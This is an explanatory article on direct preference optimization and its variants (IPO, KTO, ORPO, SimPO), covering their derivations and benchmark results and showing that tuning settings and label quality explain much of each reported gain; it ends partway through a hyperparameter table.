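# How the Rapid Spread of Preference-Optimization Variants Shaped Beliefs About Which Alignment Methods Work

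## What is direct preference optimization, and what did it replace?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model preferred one response in each pair. Researchers at Stanford University released DPO in May 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT feasible. Over the next two years, other groups published dozens of variants, and most of their papers reported an improvement on the original. How far those reports justified people's beliefs about alignment methods depends on the details of how the models were trained and tested.

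### The three stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of each token in a response gives the probability of the whole response. A model trained only on web pages can continue a document well but is poor at following instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this problem by turning GPT-3 into a series of models named InstructGPT.

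OpenAI's team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training GPT-3 to imitate answers that contractors had written for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields preference pairs, which consist of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. People often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one, though OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

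To turn pairs into scores, RLHF commonly relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, and which is also close kin to chess ratings. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of someone preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

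$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation of DPO relies on this property.

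Nobody can observe the hidden rewards, so the team trained a reward model to estimate them. They took the SFT model, removed the layer that outputs words, and trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and response. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) for each pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

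This is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

The last stage trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, called the policy in reinforcement learning, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is beta times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses generated by the model in training. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. This penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its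 training data, and because a model trained only to maximize reward can collapse into a few high-scoring answers.

Language models generate text by picking discrete tokens, so researchers cannot simply differentiate this objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) became the usual tool. It is a reinforcement learning algorithm that has the model write responses, scores them, and updates the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT's set-up used four networks: the model in training, the reference model, the reward model, and a value function that estimates future reward. Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Ouyang and colleagues specified that they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of their labelers and researchers. In the literature that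 followed, "alignment" likewise mostly means producing responses that people or judges prefer.

### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept the objective above and looked for a way to optimize it without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Their argument has four steps.

It starts by solving the objective on paper. Moving the penalty inside the average leaves $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ to maximize, which is the same as minimizing the average of $\log\big(\pi / (\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})\big)$. The denominator is the reference model with each response reweighted according to its reward. Those weights do not add up to one, but dividing them by their sum, $Z(x)$, turns them into a proper probability distribution. The average then becomes a KL divergence from that distribution, apart from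 a term that $\pi$ cannot affect. A KL divergence reaches its minimum only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

For example, suppose only two responses are possible, and the reference model gives a probability of 20% to the one whose reward is one point higher. The optimal policy raises that probability to 23% when beta is 5, 40% when beta is 1, and 65% when beta is 0.5. The formula is of little direct use for a real model because $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every response the model could write.

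The next step is to read the equation backwards. Let $h^*(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable the optimal policy makes a response than the reference model does. Taking logarithms and rearranging then expresses the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

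The paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", means that comparing a trained model with its reference model gives a score for any response, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt.

Now the Bradley-Terry model comes back in. It uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses. It cancels:

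$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h^*(y_w) - \beta\, h^*(y_l)\big)$$

What remains is to put the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, which turns $h^*$ into $h_\theta$, and to adjust that model until the observed preferences are as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

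The DPO loss has the same form as the reward model's loss, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the reward. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint as implicit in the use of the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, the substitution loses no generality, because each reward function that the Bradley-Terry model can distinguish has a policy that represents it. But the equivalence with RLHF applies only at the optimum and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula. It does not guarantee that training on a finite set of pairs produces the same model that PPO would.

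### What the gradient, beta and the learning rate do

Each training step on a pair raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the change depends on how badly the model currently ranks the two. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair counts equally. Later, pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect, and pairs in the wrong order have the most. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a method without this weighting, which simply raised one probability and lowered the other, the model's summaries of Reddit posts degenerated into the word "when" over and over.

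Beta sets how far the model has to move from the reference before a pair has little further effect on training. With beta at 0.1, the two log-ratios must differ by 20 for the preference's implied probability to reach 88%, whereas with beta at 0.5 a difference of 4 is enough. A larger beta therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. The learning rate scales the change to the model's weights at each step. Roughly, beta and the data determine where the optimum lies, while the learning rate and the number of passes through the data determine how far training gets toward it and how smoothly. The original defaults were a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with beta raised to 0.5 for summarization.

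### Why it was easy to take up

Anyone who could run supervised fine-tuning could run DPO. There is no reward model to train, and the model does not have to write anything during training. A program needs four numbers for each pair, the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response under the model in training and under the reference model. In outline, the loss is then:

```
model_gap = logp_model(chosen) - logp_model(rejected)
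ref_gap   = logp_ref(chosen)   - logp_ref(rejected)
loss      = -log(sigmoid(beta * (model_gap - ref_gap)))
```

Since the reference model never changes, its numbers can also come from a single pass over the data beforehand. This roughly halves peak memory, according to Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF. (Nathan Lambert is a researcher who worked on both of the early DPO successes described below.)

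DPO in its basic form trains offline, on a fixed set of responses collected in advance, often from other models, whereas PPO trains online, with the model continually producing new responses and learning from their scores. The original DPO method called for sampling response pairs from the reference model, but Rafailov and colleagues expected most users to reuse public datasets. When the model that generated a dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, so that the reference would resemble the source of the data. Lambert considers offline training simpler and more stable, but thinks its best achievable performance is slightly lower because the dataset's coverage is limited.

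The evidence in the original paper was encouraging but fairly narrow, since the only head-to-head comparison with PPO on human preference data was one summarization task. The largest models had 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as judge, the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The team had barely tuned beta. They had no working PPO model for dialogue (a publicly available one did no better than a base model), so as a stand-in they drew 128 responses and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

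### The first successes

DPO did not catch on immediately. In the spring of 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and most open models described as aligned had only gone through SFT. Finding data and settings that worked for DPO, including surprisingly low learning rates, took until about the autumn. A related method, SLiC-HF (sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback), had come out slightly before DPO but failed to catch on. Lambert attributes this to "a combination of luck and effectiveness" in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

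Zephyr, which a team at the AI company Hugging Face released in October 2023, was the model that changed opinions. The team (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, *Zephyr*, 2023) fine-tuned Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 dialogues generated by GPT-3.5. For preference data, they used UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four model-written responses rated by GPT-4. They used the top-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, so the whole process ran without any human annotation. The training runs typically took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors.

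Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades answers to two-part questions from 1 to 10. Meta's Llama 2 Chat, which has ten times as many parameters and was trained with costly human feedback, scored 6.86. The comparison is weak evidence about DPO against PPO, because the two models also differed in their base model and their data. The team's own breakdown is a better guide. Mistral scored 6.64 after one round of SFT. A second round of SFT, on the top-rated UltraFeedback responses, lowered the score to 6.19, while using DPO for the second round instead raised it to 7.00. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the same DPO step raised the win rate only from 85.7% to 86.1%, well within the error margin. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 as a judge tends to favor models trained on its own output, and they did not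 study safety.

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, November 2023) tested DPO on larger models. It introduced Tülu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2 by the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, and applied Zephyr's DPO settings unchanged at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Training was stable at every size, and the largest run took about a week on 512 cores of Google's specialized chips. In *RLHF progress*, a post about the release in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert wrote that the first attempt at 70 billion parameters had worked, which had never happened before in Lambert's career. The post also discussed the months-old dispute over DPO versus PPO.

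DPO raised the 70-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval from 86.6% to 95.1% and its MT-Bench score from 7.49 to 7.89. Its scores for knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed. Its score on TydiQA, a test of question answering in several languages, fell from 53.6 to 35.8, which Ivison and colleagues attributed to training data that were mostly in English. Its average across all the tests fell slightly, from 73.8 to 72.1.

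## What do the variants change, and why did so many appear?

Most variants replace one or two parts of DPO's loss. In the formulas below, $h(y)$ is again the log-ratio of a response against the reference model, and $g = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$ is the gap between the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$. DPO's loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta g)$.

### IPO

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) examined what happens to DPO when everyone prefers the same response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 100% requires an infinite difference in reward, so widening the gap always lowers DPO's loss. At the optimum, the rejected response has a probability of zero, however large beta is. They pointed out that small samples can produce this situation by accident. If a dataset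 has only one judgment on a pair, a response that 80% of people would prefer can look as if everyone prefers it. They argued that RLHF suffers less because its reward model tends to underfit, and so never assigns the extreme rewards needed to fit the data exactly.

Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the gap a target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(g - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

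IPO's loss is zero at the target and rises beyond it. Suppose there are only two possible responses, the reference model gives each a 50% probability, and everyone prefers the same one. DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 100% at any beta, while IPO's gives it 62% when beta is 1 and 99% when beta is 0.1.

Azar and colleagues experimented only on toy problems with three or four options. They trained no language models, so they reported no gain on any language benchmark. In one problem, DPO settled on an option that beat one rival 99% of the time and lost to the other two 75% of the time, while IPO settled on the option that beat each of its rivals 75% of the time. This is good evidence that the fault exists in principle, but little evidence of how often it matters in a real training run, which usually stops long before the optimum.

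### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, objected to the data that DPO needs. Preference pairs are scarce and expensive, whereas simple approval or disapproval of a single answer is cheap to collect. Their method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, borrows from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each response has its own loss. Leaving out optional weights for the two classes, the loss is

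$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y) - z_0)\big) \;\text{ if } y \text{ is good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - h(y))\big) \;\text{ if } y \text{ is bad}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is a rough estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model overall, computed by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. If training makes good answers more likely only by moving the model away from the reference model overall, $z_0$ rises too and the loss does not improve. The loss curve also flattens at both ends, so an example that the model gets very wrong has almost no effect on training. This limits the harm from mislabeled examples, but it may also prevent the model from learning from difficult examples that are labeled correctly.

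To compare the two methods on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split every preference pair into one good and one bad example. They reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. The most striking difference was on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where Zephyr's SFT model scored 40.0% after DPO training on UltraFeedback and 53.5% after KTO training on the same dataset. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the difference was 0.4 points. For the Pythia models, they found no significant difference in win rate.

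Their paper made more modest claims than many that followed. It concluded that no single loss is best everywhere and predicted that DPO would do better on preferences with little noise or contradiction. In a control experiment, an offline version of PPO with dummy rewards of +1 for chosen responses and -1 for rejected ones performed as well as DPO on every model except the largest. If such a crude signal works this well, the exact shape of the loss may matter less than the number of papers about it suggests.

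### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, wanted to remove a whole stage of training. DPO normally follows a round of SFT, and they showed that SFT has an unwelcome side effect. When they fine-tuned a small model on chosen responses alone, the probability of the rejected responses rose as well, since nothing in the SFT loss discourages them. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds that discouragement to SFT itself. Let $p(y)$ be the average probability per token, meaning the exponential of the mean log-probability. The loss is

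$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) \;-\; \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT on the chosen response. The second compares the odds of the two responses, with $\lambda$ setting its weight. The loss uses no reference model.

AlpacaEval 2, a harder version of AlpacaEval, compares a model's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. Microsoft's Phi-2 had a win rate of 6.35% when trained with ORPO, against 0.78% with SFT followed by DPO. With Mistral 7B, the win rates were much closer, at 11.33% for ORPO and 10.99% for Zephyr, each with an uncertainty of about one point. Using a cleaned version of the data raised ORPO's win rate to 12.20%.

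The DPO baselines may be unreliable. When Hong and colleagues applied SFT and then DPO to Llama 2 7B, the resulting model's outputs "could not be evaluated", which they took as support for ORPO. But Ivison and colleagues had already trained Llama 2 with DPO at that size without trouble, so the failure more likely came from a bad run than from DPO itself. Other tests used smaller models and a reward model as judge. At 1.3 billion parameters, ORPO beat DPO 71% of the time on one dataset and 58% on the other, but at 125 million it lost narrowly on one and clearly on the other.

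ORPO also changes several things at once. *RainbowPO* (2024), which aims to combine the variants' improvements in one framework, lists the odds ratio, the SFT term, averaging over length and the lack of a reference model as features of ORPO. A higher score for ORPO as a whole cannot show that the odds ratio, which gave the method its name, was responsible.

### SimPO

The last of the four starts from a mismatch between training and use. DPO rewards a response for becoming more probable than it was under the reference model, but the reference model plays no part when the trained model writes an answer. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, looked at pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by its own implied reward. In almost half of them, the chosen response still had the lower average log-probability per token. They proposed to train on that average directly. Writing $a(y)$ for the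 log-probability of a response divided by its number of tokens, simple preference optimization (SimPO) has the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\, a(y_w) - \beta\, a(y_l) - \gamma\big)$$

The margin $\gamma$ sets how much the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected response's. Dividing by length is meant to stop the model from increasing its reward by writing longer responses.

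### One pair under five losses

A chosen response of 20 tokens might have a log-probability of -40 under the model in training and -42 under the reference model, while a rejected response of 25 tokens has -50 and -48. The log-ratios are then +2 and -2, a gap of 4. Under the model in training, both responses average -2 per token.

| Method | Settings | What enters the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
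| DPO | beta 0.1 | margin of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.513 |
| IPO | beta 0.1 | gap of 4, target of 5 | 1.0 |
| KTO | beta 0.1, reference point 0 | +2 and -2, taken separately | 0.450 for each response |
| SimPO | beta 2, margin 1 | averages of -2 and -2 | 1.313 |
| ORPO | lambda 0.1 | averages of -2 and -2 | 2.069 |

The sizes of the losses are not comparable across rows. What matters is the direction and strength of the next step.

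DPO would keep widening the gap, with about 80% of the force it applied at the start of training. At a gap of 20, the force would fall to 24%, but it would never reach zero. IPO would widen the gap from 4 to 5 and hold it there, and if a step overshot to 6, the next would narrow it again. KTO would raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one without comparing them. If the model had drifted far enough to put the reference point at 2, KTO would treat the chosen response's gain of 2 as no gain.

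SimPO scores the two responses equally, although the model has made progress. Under the reference model, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability per token, at -1.92 against -2.1, and training has closed that gap. DPO's loss reflects this change, while SimPO's depends only on the current model. SimPO would therefore still produce a strong update, and the chosen response's average would have to be 0.5 higher than the rejected one's just to meet the margin, for example -1.75 against -2.25.

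ORPO has the same tie, but its SFT term raises the chosen response's log-probability regardless of what happens to the rejected one's. At these settings, ORPO pushes the chosen response's average log-probability up about 18 times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one's down.

So the same pair can have almost no effect left on training under one loss and most of its effect still to come under another. The trained models may still not differ much, because a run uses tens of thousands of pairs, and changing the learning rate or beta can offset much of the difference in how strongly the losses act on each pair.

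### Smaller repairs

Many other variants make narrower changes:

- Conservative DPO assumes that a fixed share of the labels is wrong and mixes in a little of the loss for the reversed pair.
- R-DPO, from *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), adds a term for the difference in length, so that the model learns less from a preference that length alone could explain.
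- Cal-DPO ties the implied rewards to an absolute scale, because DPO constrains only their difference and can let the chosen response's probability fall.
- APO (anchored preference optimization) comes in versions that raise or lower the chosen response's probability, depending on whether the data are better than what the model already writes.

Label noise alone has produced a long series of methods. The problem is real, but there is no agreed measure of success, which leaves room for many solutions. Conservative DPO addressed it in 2023. *ROPO* (2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, and a finding that ten more points of noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. *DPO-PRO* (2025) treats the preference probabilities themselves as uncertain and penalizes overconfidence where the signal is weak. *RE-PO*, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, again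 criticizes existing methods for treating every label as equally reliable.

### The SimPO paper as a model of the claim

SimPO's paper is an example of a strong claim made when new variants were appearing fastest. Its abstract reported gains over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult, mostly technical prompts. Both tests use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are length-controlled win rates, which correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

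Meng and colleagues tested four setups. The two "base" setups followed Zephyr's recipe. For the two "instruct" setups, they started from finished chat models, had each model write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate scoring model to pick the best and worst answers as the preference pair.

| Set-up | AlpacaEval 2: DPO | AlpacaEval 2: SimPO | Arena-Hard: DPO | Arena-Hard: SimPO |
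|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO leads in every row, which is better evidence than most variants had. The two headline figures are the largest gains in their columns and come from different models. The strongest model made the paper well known by passing Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard. For that model, SimPO led by 4.4 points on one test and 1.2 on the other.

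Later versions of the paper qualified these claims. The first version compared SimPO with five methods, and SimPO beat all of them on Arena-Hard. A revision added three more methods, including contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which beat SimPO by 22.6 to 21.0 with Mistral's instruct model. Meng and colleagues suggested that the test might favor CPO's longer answers.

In July 2024 they also tried adding SimPO's length normalization to DPO. In the Mistral base set-up, the source of the headline 6.4-point advantage, this raised DPO's score from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO. Most of SimPO's advantage there therefore came from length normalization, and very little from dropping the reference model. With the Mistral instruct model, however, the same change lowered DPO's score from 26.8 to 21.7. The team attributed the difference to a strong length bias in the base set-up's preference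 data that was absent from the instruct set-up's data.

The same revision raised SimPO's best Llama 3 result from 44.7 to 53.7 without changing the formula. The team had replaced PairRM, the scoring model that labeled the preference pairs, with a stronger one called ArmoRM, and they credited the better labels for the improvement. Other methods also improved with the new labels, which supports this explanation. DPO rose from 40.3 to 48.2, IPO from 35.6 to 46.8 and ORPO from 28.5 to 38.1. The eight competing methods gained about 7 points on average, compared with 9 for SimPO. The new labels therefore explain most of SimPO's gain, but they may not explain all of it, because the team also changed SimPO's beta from 2.5 to 10 and its margin from 1.4 to 3.

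Better labels raised DPO's length-corrected win rate by 7.9 points, while switching from DPO to SimPO on the old labels raised it by 4.4. Plain DPO with the new labels therefore beat the original SimPO model. When both methods used the new labels, they tied at 47.5 on raw win rate, which doesn't correct for length. Meng and colleagues themselves remarked that differences between algorithms shrink as the starting model and the data improve.

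After the release, users reported that the model that scored 53.7 on AlpacaEval 2 had become worse at other tasks, and the team confirmed this in September 2024. In a test without worked examples, its accuracy had fallen from 78.5% to 57.4% on GSM8K and from 61.7% to 54.9% on MMLU. Halving the learning rate preserved nearly all of the model's mathematical ability and knowledge but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.6, so much of this model's improvement in chat scores had come with losses in other abilities.

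Google's Gemma 2 9B did not show this trade-off. SimPO raised its AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4 with little loss elsewhere, while DPO raised it to 67.8. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 59.1 and DPO 58.9, which is nearly equal. The SimPO model also ranked 25th on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes, where the original Gemma model ranked 36th. This is evidence that users preferred the model after training, but it doesn't show how SimPO compares with DPO, because the team entered only its best model.

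### Why there were so many

By mid-2024, the DPO trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for this kind of training, offered seven losses. One framework from 2026 implements 51 post-training algorithms, though not all are related to DPO. New variants were still appearing that year.

The simplest reason is how little work a variant takes. Given the log-probabilities that any DPO program already computes, several of the losses above differ by a line:

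```
gap   = (logp_model(chosen) - logp_ref(chosen)) - (logp_model(rejected) - logp_ref(rejected))
dpo   = -log(sigmoid(beta * gap))
ipo   = (gap - 1 / (2 * beta)) ** 2
simpo = -log(sigmoid(beta * (avg_logp(chosen) - avg_logp(rejected)) - gamma))
```

Theoretical frameworks that helped explain existing methods also made new variants easy to find. Azar and colleagues derived IPO from a general objective that accepts any non-decreasing function. RLHF and DPO correspond to one choice of function and IPO to another, which leaves infinitely many untried. Ethayarajh and colleagues defined a class of "human-aware losses" and proposed KTO as one member.

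Testing a new loss was also cheap. In slides on SimPO, Meng and colleagues report that the Gemma training run used 50,000 examples and 16 hours of computing time on one H100, Nvidia's leading data-center chip at the time. At a few dollars an hour, that is less than $100, not counting the cost of generating the data or of earlier runs. All the paper's training ran on one machine with eight H100s. Azar and colleagues needed only a four-core virtual machine for their toy problems.

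The data and code needed to test a new variant were free. The KTO, ORPO and SimPO papers all used UltraFeedback. Hong and colleagues ran their PPO and DPO baselines with TRL, and the SimPO team built on the code that Hugging Face had published alongside Zephyr. A newcomer could copy an entire experiment, swap the loss and rerun it. The ORPO and SimPO teams then released their own code and models, which made it easier to develop the next variant. Sharing these materials made results easier to check, but it also meant that dozens of methods were compared on the same prompts and the same few tests.

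These conditions drew in people who had been unable to work on RLHF. It took only three researchers to produce ORPO and another three to produce SimPO. Lambert credits Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models of late 2023 with having "opened the floodgates of post-training research", and recalls that iterating on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025. Three of DPO's inventors, including Rafailov, were among the four people who developed the variant R-DPO.

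Academic rewards for novelty also encouraged new variants, though it is harder to establish how much they contributed. IPO, KTO and SimPO all appeared at major machine learning conferences. A paper on a new loss can present a named method, a formula and a table of results in which the method scores highest. Spending the same weeks finding better settings for DPO would have produced a more useful result for many practitioners but a much weaker paper. Each published variant also became another baseline for the next, so the field could appear to advance steadily even though Meng and colleagues found that many variants showed no advantage over standard DPO in their tests.

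### What variety is good for

Some of these methods can do things that DPO cannot, regardless of their scores. KTO is the clearest example because it can train on a company's log of approvals and complaints, which contains no pairs and so can't be used for DPO directly. Ethayarajh and colleagues also showed that KTO tolerates lopsided data. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they discarded up to 90% of the good examples and reweighted the rest, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set of pairs. In another experiment, they kept only one response per prompt, which left no pairs and cut the data by 72%, and KTO again outperformed DPO.

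Dropping the reference model has practical benefits, but they are smaller than they sound. SimPO cut running time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation, though Meng and colleagues acknowledged that DPO can match the memory saving by running the reference model in a separate pass. ORPO halves the number of passes through a model at each step and can skip the SFT stage. However, the SimPO team tried ORPO with and without a prior SFT stage and got better results with it.

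## How much of a reported gain comes from tuning?

A benchmark score for DPO or one of its variants depends on both the loss and the training settings, chiefly the learning rate and beta. If a team tunes its own method more thoroughly than the baseline, part of the reported gain comes from the extra tuning. That part can be large, because the settings strongly affect how well these methods perform.

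### DPO's low learning rates

Zephyr and Tülu 2, the models that established DPO, both used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. In an Interconnects post, Lambert gives the usual default in machine learning as $3\times10^{-4}$, which is 600 times higher, and credits the lower rate with much of DPO's progress in late 2023. In their Hugging Face slides, *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Tunstall and Beeching recommend a rate about a hundredth of the one used for SFT. They also suggest trying betas from 0.01 to 1 and warn that the best SFT model does not necessarily become the best DPO model.

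One likely reason for the low learning rates is a side effect of DPO training. It usually lowers the probability of both responses in a pair, according to *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025). The lost probability can go to text that resembles neither response, and large training steps increase this risk.

Some early comparisons ran DPO at much higher learning rates. In the Nvidia paper *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 70B with SteerLM, a method based on supervised fine-tuning that teaches the model to write responses with requested ratings for qualities such as helpfulness. Their model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench. They trained the baselines on other public data, and of these, PPO scored 7.21 and two DPO models scored 6.94 and 6.98.

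Wang and colleagues ran DPO at a learning rate of $9\times10^{-6}$, which is 18 times the rate used for Zephyr, nine times the default in the original DPO paper, and almost twice the rate they used for SFT. They ran PPO at a tenth of DPO's rate and chose its final checkpoint by testing on held-out prompts. DPO still improved on the SFT model's score of 6.29, so the DPO runs did not fail outright, but the comparison is weak evidence that DPO is worse than PPO.

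Nvidia's follow-up project, *HelpSteer2* (2024), used far lower learning rates. Its first round of DPO ran at $2\times10^{-7}$ and a further round, after a search, at $9\times10^{-8}$, a hundredth of the earlier project's rate. Beta had also fallen, from 0.2 to 0.001, so the learning rate was not the only change.

SimPO is just as sensitive. In advice to users, its developers call the learning rate the most critical setting and warn that $10^{-5}$ can make a model write incoherent sentences or repeat itself endlessly. Meng and colleagues used different settings for each of their four main models:

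| Set-up | Learning rate | Beta | Margin | Margin divided by beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | $3\times10^{-7}$ | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | $6\times10^{-7}$ | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | $10^{-6}$ | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 |

SimPO's developers later advised users to try margins of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.4 times beta. None of the four models in the table has a margin in that range. The developers also relayed a suggestion from researchers at Meta that a beta of about 10 could work better than 2 or 2.5, the only values covered in the original search. So even the developers had probably not found SimPO's best settings when they first published it.

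### A map of DPO's settings

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues report the most detailed measurements in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026). They applied plain DPO to five sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each run made one pass through about 259,000 preference pairs.

The team trained every model with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 times $10^{-6}$) and beta (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04). They added more combinations where these looked promising, for a total of 18 at 4 billion parameters. They evaluated the trained models on four chat tests scored by a model judge and seven tests with fixed scoring rules, such as GSM8K. Including some additional runs on Llama models and a second dataset, the study took nearly 12,000 H100 GPU-hours.

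At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, which means a judge would prefer the better model's answer about 84.5% of the time. DPO's advantage over the SFT model was 176 points, a preference rate of about 73%. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than the choice to use DPO at all, and the worst settings left the model worse than when it started.

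The best settings also depended on the size of the model and on the type of test:

| Model size | Best for chat tests: learning rate, beta | Best for the other tests: learning rate, beta |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.04 |
| 1.7 billion | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 | $8\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 4 billion | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $2\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
| 8 billion | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.01 |
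| 14 billion | $4\times10^{-7}$, 0.01 | $4\times10^{-6}$, 0.02 |

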